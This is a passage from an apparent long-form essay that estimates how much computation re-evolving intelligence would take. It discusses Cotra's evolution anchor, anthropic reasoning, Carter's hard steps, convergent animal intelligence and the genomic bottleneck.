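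By Cotra's estimates, training Grok 4 took as much computation as fifty seconds of evolution. That was also about 500 times the computation a human brain performs by the age of 32, which she put at 10²⁴ FLOP. Treating a machine's training as the equivalent of evolution rather than of a single lifetime therefore raises the estimated computation by seventeen orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose that this growth continues without limit and that someone can devote the largest run of the year entirely to an evolutionary search. The number of years from Grok 4 to a given total is then

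years = log(total ÷ 5 × 10²⁶) ÷ log 5.

For Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, this comes to about 20 years. The table compares that with the time needed if spending stays flat and computing power grows only as fast as hardware did in Shulman and Bostrom's figures, tenfold every 6.7 years.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years at fivefold annual growth | Years at tenfold per 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 20 | 96 |
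| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neurons (recomputed) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 21 | 99 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 25 | 119 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 35 | 166 |

The third column is not a forecast. Part of the fivefold growth comes from higher spending, and Epoch AI says that training costs rise 3.5-fold each year. After 20 years at that rate, a training run would cost about 76 billion times as much. If the first run cost $100 million, the last would cost tens of thousands of times the world's annual output.

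Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, which would bring the largest training run to about 10³⁰ FLOP, still eleven orders of magnitude short of Cotra's figure. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Companies also have other uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they spend a lot of computation on experiments to find better training methods, and that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals.

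The table also shows how much the timing depends on the assumed growth rate. If computation grows fivefold a year, reaching a total a billion times larger takes only 13 more years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts a related complaint about Cotra's forecast from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who thought the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue indefinitely. If it does, people will eventually have enough computation for almost any method, however absurd.

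### What could make the search cheaper

An engineer would not have to repeat the whole search, since much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding its inefficiencies could reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but they could not say whether that meant "5 or 10 or 25". In their middle case, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10³⁹ FLOP, which is still infeasible. A reduction of 25 leaves 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the K computer could have done in under an hour. The estimate is too uncertain to settle whether re-evolving intelligence is feasible, but it shows that the answer depends almost entirely on how efficient the search is.

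Simulating fewer animals is one obvious way to reduce the computation. Cotra points out that the number of animals in nature depends on how many the environment can feed, which need not be the number that would evolve intelligence with the least computation. If a search needed only a billion worm-sized animals at a time instead of 10²¹, her total would fall to 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Nobody knows whether a billion would be enough. A smaller population also tries fewer mutations in each generation, so useful ones would take longer to appear.

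Better tests would help too, because survival is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose a mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 1 per cent, while luck makes the actual number vary by as much as its average. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of animals, so about 10,000 animals must carry the mutation before the error is as small as the advantage. A test with a tenth of the noise would need only about 100. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that a program could measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain for a lifetime.

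Gradient descent might save more than either. To find the slope of the score for each weight by trial and error, an engineer has to change the weights one at a time and score the network after each change, which takes a billion trials for a billion weights. Backpropagation finds all billion slopes with about as much computation as a few trials. This doesn't mean that gradient descent is a billion times as efficient as natural selection, which alters genes without measuring slopes. Also, no one can calculate slopes for the number of an animal's surviving descendants, so an engineer would first have to find a different score that still leads to intelligence.

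In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected the main criticisms of Cotra's figure. One critic, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. Ahuja and Schmidt had a similar doubt, because the anchor, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 should be about as capable as a nematode. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which equals two seconds of evolution by Cotra's figures.

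### What could make it more expensive

Both totals cover only what happens inside nervous systems and leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) argued that Cotra's total was too low for this reason. He suggested existing simulations for comparison, including the video game Minecraft, whose recommended hardware performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a model of the Earth's atmosphere that ran on a machine about 80 times as fast.

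Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these for a billion years would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. But this assumes that one copy of the simulated world is enough for all the animals. A computer that runs Minecraft serves one player, and Cotra's search has 10²¹ animals alive at once. If each animal needed as much computation as Minecraft, their surroundings would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times as much as their brains. For the world to take no more computation than the brains, each animal's share of it would have to run on at most 10,000 FLOP/s. That may be enough for a worm in simple simulated soil, but it seems unlikely to be enough for an ape that uses tools and lives in a group.

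Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve and gave up after about 15 hours. They could not find a principled way to decide how detailed the world should be, how much of the Earth it should include, or which periods of history to skip. For instance, simulating only what human senses can detect would leave out microbes, which greatly influenced human evolution.

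Using robots instead of simulated organisms would avoid the computation needed to simulate physics, but the robots would have to evolve in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years to repeat, even if engineers could build robots that survive and reproduce in the wild.

Jennifer Lin, another of Cotra's critics, doubts that anyone yet knows how to specify as wide a range of brain designs for a computer to search as evolution had. That range included brains with signals running forwards and backwards and structures that change during an animal's life. A program that can't represent the right kind of brain will never find one, however long it runs.

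Some people have tried to avoid these choices by estimating the cost of the whole Earth. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose allowed one FLOP per second for every atom:

10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for everything else × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of 10⁶ arbitrary and think that one FLOP per atom is much too low, because atoms interact. But nobody has given a good reason to think that re-evolving intelligence would require simulating every atom in body parts such as toenails.

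Ege Erdil based his estimate on energy instead. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and at 3 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, a year's sunlight could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits. Erdil reduced this figure by about eleven orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer, each FLOP takes many erasures, real systems use far more energy than the limit, and most sunlight does nothing for evolution. This gave 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

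Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this by assuming that the Earth computes no more efficiently than a human body does, and got an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Their result is hard to reproduce. A body uses roughly 100 watts, and at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, a billion years of sunlight would power about 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Their figure is about two million times lower, and their description of the method doesn't explain the difference, so it isn't good evidence that Cotra's total was too high. Ahuja and Schmidt also acknowledge a more basic limitation of energy estimates, which is that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A limit on what the Earth could have computed is therefore not a limit on the computation needed to simulate it.

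If intelligence evolved on Earth only through unusual luck, repeating evolution once would probably fail, and the estimate would have to include the computation for many attempts. Erdil thinks this would raise the total by at most six orders of magnitude.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that biological totals are a poor guide to how much computation AI will need, because engineers and evolution use computation in different ways. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) presents this argument as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. The first is with Moravec, whose 1988 book predicted human-level AI by about 2010.

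He expected AI to arrive through new methods that nobody could yet describe, just as nobody could have described the transformer before it was invented. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account of his argument, extrapolating from the methods of 2020 is like supposing that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have matched GPT-3 if it had run on a big enough computer. They also quote the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison to a Victorian scientist who tries to predict the first spaceship by measuring how fast ships are getting bigger, and who could extrapolate their length perfectly without knowing anything about rockets.

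Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits rather than give an exact date. If a blind search succeeded with a certain amount of computation, engineers who find something better should need less, and Yudkowsky's new methods would only make AI arrive sooner. This is a good answer, but the evolution anchor can serve as a limit only if it includes everything the blind search used, and it leaves out the world in which the animals lived.

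Cotra also had some evidence that biology is informative about engineering. The AI researcher Paul Christiano briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. These gaps are small next to the ones in this dispute. But Christiano compared making and running things, while the evolution anchor concerns the effort of designing them. The Wright brothers designed an aeroplane with a tiny fraction of the trials that produced birds, even if their aeroplane used more energy than a bird.

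In reply to Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman argued that new methods in the history of AI mostly follow from more computing power, because researchers fairly quickly find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power. On this view, a forecaster who tracks computation is also tracking new ideas. His argument supports forecasts based on computation in general, but it doesn't make the number of nematodes more relevant to them.

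Astral Codex Ten reviewed the dispute in 2026 and found each side partly right. It found that progress since 2020 had come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed, and that methods had not changed as radically as Yudkowsky had seemed to predict. But Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. Her report had put the chance of transformative AI at 50 per cent by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her largest error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the real figure was nearer 200 per cent. In a 2025 review, John Crox corrected the growth rates in a later version of her model, which moved the predicted date to 2030.

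These corrections don't change the estimate of how much computation evolution used. The forecast hardly depends on that estimate. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model's dates barely change when you keep only the anchor based on the human brain, with tasks that take hours to days.

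## Whether our own existence shows that intelligence is easy to find

Estimates such as Shulman and Bostrom's 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s cover a single run of evolution, and a second run might not produce intelligence. The only run we know of did, but we could not have found ourselves in a failed run, because a planet where intelligence never evolves has no observers.

Inferring from our own existence that intelligence is easy to find runs into an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, illustrates this by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. Sonar's presence on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because people could have evolved on a planet without it. The presence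 of intelligence is not the same kind of evidence, since any planet where people evolved would have it.

### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution produces human-level intelligence only by extraordinary luck, on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Either way, every civilisation that exists will find that evolution produced it.

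Hard Intelligence would undermine both Chalmers's argument and the plan to rerun the evolutionary search on computers, since both depend on the premise that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.

Counting the creatures that have lived doesn't show whether intelligence is easy to find. Eric Baum put their number at between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ and argued that this was too few for evolution to have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom point out that he considered only one planet. With enough planets, a brute-force search will succeed somewhere even if it fails on almost all of them, and anyone able to count the creatures will live on a planet where it succeeded.

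### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this and discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

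The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you might have been. Suppose that this means everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is. So

P(heads) = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101.

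Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers like you. Before you learn your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number favours heads by a factor of 100, which makes the two equally likely, because the same ten rooms contain someone in your position whichever way the coin fell.

Shulman gives an everyday case that makes SIA attractive. A radio show calls one random number from the directory if a coin lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails more likely. Nobody disputes this, because you might easily not have received a call. But people disagree about whether existing is like receiving a call, since someone who isn't called can still notice that the phone didn't ring, while someone who never existed couldn't notice anything.

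He also mentions betting as a reason to accept SIA. If everyone in the rooms bet a dollar on tails before learning their number, a thousand people would win after tails and ten would lose after heads. That makes tails a good bet for the group, but a defender of SSA can reply that tails pays more people without being more probable.

### Why SIA makes the evidence almost irrelevant

SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that many times more planets would produce observers like us if it were true. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the biological evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence, someone who accepts SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

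But SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because it counts only observers whose situation matches ours, and we find ourselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved very quickly, fewer civilisations would appear this late. If it were very common, aliens might have colonised the Earth before people evolved. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be somewhat rare, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. It also favours explanations for the absence of aliens that allow many civilisations like ours, such as travel between stars being impossible. Someone who initially gave such explanations a 0.1 per cent chance would come to think them more likely than intelligence being extremely rare.

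Many people object to drawing such strong conclusions about biology from so little biological evidence. Shulman calls the result "almost an a priori argument", meaning it hardly depends on observation. A stranger consequence of SIA is that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that the world is like that. One commenter on Shulman and Bostrom's paper blamed this on careless reasoning about infinity rather than on SIA. That may be right about the infinite case, but the factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is finite and also overwhelms the evidence.

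Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the evidence matters more. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether it evolves easily or rarely. Their existence therefore favours neither hypothesis. But SSA does allow inferences about anything that observers did not need in order to exist. Suppose that echolocation (biological sonar) appears on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of otherwise similar planets with civilisations, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. The same method works for intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors.

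### Clever animals on other branches

Observers must find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not necessarily elsewhere. Evidence from convergent evolution is therefore largely free of this selection effect, because it comes from separate lineages that developed the same ability independently.

Shulman and Bostrom give three main examples. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools and communicate by sight. Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants and humans last shared an ancestor about 100 million years ago, and one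 review judged elephants comparable to non-human apes in tool use, sense of number and behaviour in front of mirrors.

These animals make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from the worm-like ancestor to memory, complex learning and tool use. If it had needed such luck, people would expect to find those abilities only in their own lineage. This supports the evolutionary argument, because much of what an AI designer wants to reproduce evolved after that ancestor.

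Shulman and Bostrom would give the evidence from convergence less weight the more one doubts that the animals' kind of intelligence can scale up. Chess programs beat the best human players, but nobody can turn their methods into general intelligence by improving them. Octopus brains might similarly be good at what octopuses do but a poor starting point for anything more.

The lineages could also owe their intelligence to a lucky development in a common ancestor. Eyes evolved separately many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some of the genes that regulate their growth. The common ancestor already had both, as well as neurons, which evolved only once on Earth, according to Shulman and Bostrom. An obscure feature of those early neurons may have made octopus, crow and human intelligence possible, and evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky to find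 it. We can't rule this out by counting intelligent species, because they would all have inherited the feature.

No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence about whether the last stage was hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Humans have caused many extinctions and occupied the niche that a second tool-making species would need.

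### Whether birds and mammals evolved their brain circuits separately

The case of the crow depends partly on how much of its brain evolved independently. In mammals, sophisticated processing takes place in the neocortex, a layered sheet within a larger region called the pallium. Birds have a pallium but no neocortex, yet both groups pass sensory information through a similar chain of neurons. One kind receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain; another combines them; and a third sends the result elsewhere. Either the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had this circuit, or it evolved more than once.

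Three studies published in Science in February 2025 examined the question. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, then recorded where the marked cells ended up. In one of the chick's two main circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other neurons in the circuit form before them. The circuits' excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, also come from different regions of the embryo in chicks and mice. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar function.

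In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the brain circuits of birds and mammals to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison also illustrates the problem of shared ancestors. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but their wings evolved from forelimbs that both had inherited. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active, may be the brain's counterpart to the forelimb, because Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that these neurons had changed little since birds and mammals last shared an ancestor, about 320 million years ago.

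The other two studies found more in common between the brains. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while most excitatory types outside the hippocampus have diverged. But some of the bird's excitatory neurons have gene activity similar to that of neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Gene activity in two separate parts of the bird pallium also becomes more alike late in development. Similar gene activity can therefore result from convergence, and where a neuron forms doesn't always determine what it will do. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off, and also found close matches among inhibitory neurons.

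Later work has not ended the disagreement. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* interprets the recent studies as showing that inhibitory neurons are mostly old and excitatory ones have diverged. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* still describes a long-standing debate over how parts of the pallium correspond.

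If Rueda-Alaña and colleagues are right, a useful circuit evolved at least twice, starting from much the same inhibitory cells. That counts against the idea that the circuit was the lucky step. It is less informative about reasoning, because these are sensory circuits. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns like those of the mammalian cortex in the bird's pallium, but only in its sensory areas, and Betty presumably needed more than sensory processing to bend the wire. Octopuses remain the better evidence for independent evolution, since their ancestors separated from ours long before either had a complex brain.

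### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from when people appeared. Evolution took roughly half of the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years to produce them. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people would expect to find themselves on a younger planet. Carter thought the usual time was unrelated to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two matched. He inferred that intelligence usually takes far longer than a planet has, and that the Earth was one of the few places where it arrived in time.

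Carter attributed the difficulty to a few "hard steps", each essential to human evolution and each unlikely to happen while the planet remains habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes a hundredth of an hour on average, and the hardest takes a hundred hours. If you hear only about the attempts that succeed, all the difficult locks seem to take about the same time. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would appear to take 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average.

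On the rare planets that complete every step, the dates of the hard steps are like points scattered at random over the habitable period, and they divide it into gaps of equal average length. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected date of the last of n steps as

t = n × T ÷ (n + 1),

where T is the length of the habitable period. One hard step would on average happen halfway through, and the last of four would happen four-fifths of the way through. Carter's original figures suggested one or two. Newer models give the Earth only about another billion years of habitability, which puts humans at around four-fifths and suggests about four. The title of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), an update of the calculation, gives a slightly higher number.

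The dates also limit the likely number of hard steps. The chance that all n steps would be finished within the first four-fifths of the habitable period is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21 per cent for seven steps, about 1 per cent for twenty and 2 in ten billion for a hundred. So human evolution probably didn't involve hundreds of hard steps. The calculation doesn't limit how unlikely each step was, because on planets where all the steps occur, the difficulty of a hard step hardly affects when it happens.

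### The 2025 dispute over the model

Geologists and biologists have reason to question Carter's assumption that when intelligence evolves on a planet depends only on luck. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examine the five most commonly proposed hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

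Mills and colleagues think an innovation may seem unique for other reasons. It may have happened several times but left only one line of survivors. The ancestors of algae and plants, for instance, acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists probably wouldn't know that this had happened twice. The first organism to make an innovation may also prevent others from repeating it by occupying all the available space.

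Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been suitable for people for just the last 9 per cent of its history. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but their alternative undermines Carter's reason for proposing it.

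Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and adds them to the model. Suppose the delays between steps total 1.5 billion years. With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and n hard steps, the expected date of the last step is (5.7n + 1.5) ÷ (n + 1) billion years. Setting this equal to the date of human origins, about 4.6 billion years, gives n = 2.7. Watson therefore favours two or three hard steps, with photosynthesis, complex cells and humans as candidates.

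He proposes looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of planets around other stars, together with gases such as methane that react with it. Finding them together would suggest that photosynthesis is common and count against his model. But this test has little bearing on AI, because an engineer with a computer doesn't need to invent photosynthesis.

The last candidate, human intelligence, matters much more. Watson counts it as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues reply that other animals share nearly every ability behind human technology, at least to some degree, and that humans may have driven their closest competitors to extinction. This could explain why no second technological species followed humans, but not why the first took so long to appear. They also mention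 that an earlier industrial civilisation might have left no detectable trace, which is true but is not evidence that one existed.

Even if oxygen became sufficient only 400 million years ago, the final stage was probably not quick. If a technological species had a constant chance of appearing and took 20 million years on average, the chance of waiting 400 million years would be e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The final stage may have required one very lucky step, or many small improvements that each took time and led fairly predictably to the next. The second possibility is close to the smooth path of Non-hard Intelligence, but we can't tell from the date alone which is right.

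### The cost of a search that may need luck

The evolutionary argument is only slightly weakened for someone who accepts SIA. Evolution may have needed several orders of magnitude more than one planet to produce intelligence, but not 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and an engineer could allow for that when estimating the computing power required.

Under SSA, the strongest evidence covers the period between the worm-like ancestor and animals such as crows and octopuses, when evolution on one planet produced clever animals several times. Repeating that part of the search should therefore take no more computation than evolution used, provided that the engineer starts with something as good as the ancestor's nervous system and an environment as demanding as the Earth. That is still an enormous amount of computation, but the estimate doesn't have to include a vast number of other planets where evolution failed.

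Shulman and Bostrom imagine that some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to appear usually can't scale up to human intelligence and prevents better kinds from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but we couldn't tell that from the dates. Engineers, like Turing's experimenter, could abandon a design that didn't scale.

Our own lineage is the only known case of clever animals evolving human-level intelligence. The hard-steps model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, but a single step could have been of any difficulty. Ege Erdil's allowance of six orders of magnitude for luck may be sensible, but the timing evidence does not favor six over sixty.

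An engineer would at least need fewer attempts than nature to get through hard steps. Suppose intelligence requires two steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance on a given planet, so that only one planet in a trillion completes both. An engineer could save the population that passed the first step and restart from there, which would take about two million attempts on average, each covering only part of the search. But this works only if the engineer can tell when the first step has happened, and it doesn't help with a single step that succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

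Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SSA gives mixed, perhaps moderate, support to the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve. That seems fair, since the evidence from animals and dates rules out many ways it could have been hard. Shulman points out that if the stage from chimpanzees to humans was also easy, engineers who build a machine as capable as a chimpanzee may have little warning before one reaches the human level.

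## How much of the brain's wiring the genome specifies

Evolution's results reach each new brain mainly through the genome, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Engineers may therefore have much less design to recover than the size of evolution's search suggests. But the genome may be of little use to anyone who can't reproduce the growth that turns it into a brain.

### The arithmetic of the bottleneck

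DNA has four possible letters at each position, so each position holds two bits. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, put the human genome at about 3.2 billion positions, or base pairs, and the human brain at about 86 billion neurons. The genome can therefore hold at most

3.2 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits,

which is 0.8 gigabytes.

A full list of the brain's connections would have to name the neuron on the far side of every synapse. Singling out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, the list takes

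86 × 10⁹ × 1,000 × 36 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ bits,

nearly 500,000 times what the genome can hold. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, it takes nearly 5 million times as much. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, did the same calculation with rounder numbers and concluded that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small. His own numbers give slightly less than six, but nothing in his argument depends on the difference.

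Even a more compact list of connections would not fit in the genome. If each neuron could connect only to its million nearest neighbours, each address would need 20 bits, and the list would still be 270,000 times too long. *Lost in translation* mentions a common estimate that allows one bit per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bits, and calls its assumptions implausible. Even that total is about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome, which must also specify the rest of the body.

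This mismatch is the genomic bottleneck, and it applies only to large brains. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others takes about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, enough for about two thousand copies of that table, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

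A human genome has to contain rules for growing the brain's wiring rather than a list of every connection. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, though a grid is much simpler than a brain. Other rules match neurons by the molecules on their surfaces. A genome can also reuse the same rules to build many copies of a circuit, and neuroscientists have long suspected that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

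Any part of the finished wiring that doesn't follow from the rules must come from chance or experience, but the arithmetic can't show how large that part is. A genome of 0.8 gigabytes is compatible with Turing's picture of the child's brain as a notebook of mostly blank sheets, but also with a newborn that already has most of its adult abilities. To choose between these, we have to look at what animals can do before they have had time to learn.

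### What animals can do without learning it

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning. A spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea.

Zador's best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't be learning the design from her.

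Zador was answering AI researchers who thought that animals must have some powerful, undiscovered method of learning, because artificial networks need so much data. One network that answered questions about images had trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many answers in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds without sleeping. Yann LeCun and others concluded that children learn mostly from unlabelled experience. Zador replied that this can't be the whole explanation, because many animals function well after a day or less of life, which leaves little time for learning of any kind.

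Natural selection favours animals that are born with abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when the environment changes too quickly for the genome to adapt. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

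Many abilities are partly innate and partly learned. When young rats first explore an open space outside the nest, they already form a map of it in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Their ability to make maps is innate, though they have to learn the map of each place. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but have to learn whose face is whose.

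These examples show that a small genome can produce complicated behaviour, such as burrow-building in mice. They are weaker evidence about human reasoning, because people have to learn skills such as algebra, and Zador himself describes humans as an outlier that may spend more time learning than any other animal.

Zador thinks that training a network from random weights does what evolution and lifetime learning together do for an animal, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". If so, needing far more examples than a child does doesn't show that a network's learning rule is worse, because the child starts with the results of evolution. However, those results have to fit into the genome's 0.8 gigabytes, no matter how many quadrillions of animals contributed to them.

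His conclusion about AI goes further than this evidence. He argued that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, so only a machine with a structure like the brain's could match it. He compared such machines' rivals to an aeroplane, which flies faster than any bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish. He suggested that neuroscience could supply the missing structure, and that engineers should aim first for the intelligence of a mouse.

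Language has turned out to be an exception. Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, interviewed Zador after the success of ChatGPT. Zador agrees that its architecture is very unlike a brain. Until the week he tried it, he had insisted that no language model could be any good without grounding, meaning some connection between its words and the physical world. The earlier version failed when he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length. "Yes, I was wrong," he said. This shows that at least one central human ability doesn't require a brainlike structure, though it doesn't refute his view about building nests or loading dishwashers.

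### Passing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a small artificial network, the g-network, to generate the weights of a larger one, the p-network, which performs the task. The g-network corresponds to the genome and the p-network to the animal's brain.

Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for each possible connection sets every weight in the p-network. This loosely resembles how neurons in an embryo recognise each other by surface molecules, but it leaves out almost everything else about growth.

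To find a good g-network, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated a cycle:

1. They trained the p-network briefly on its task.
2. They trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could.
3. They replaced the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation and started again.

Training on handwritten digit recognition ran for 500 cycles, with 10,000 images in each. The g-network was too small to memorise the p-network's weights, so it could reproduce them well only if they followed a pattern. Each cycle therefore pushed the p-network towards weights that both worked for the task and had a short description.

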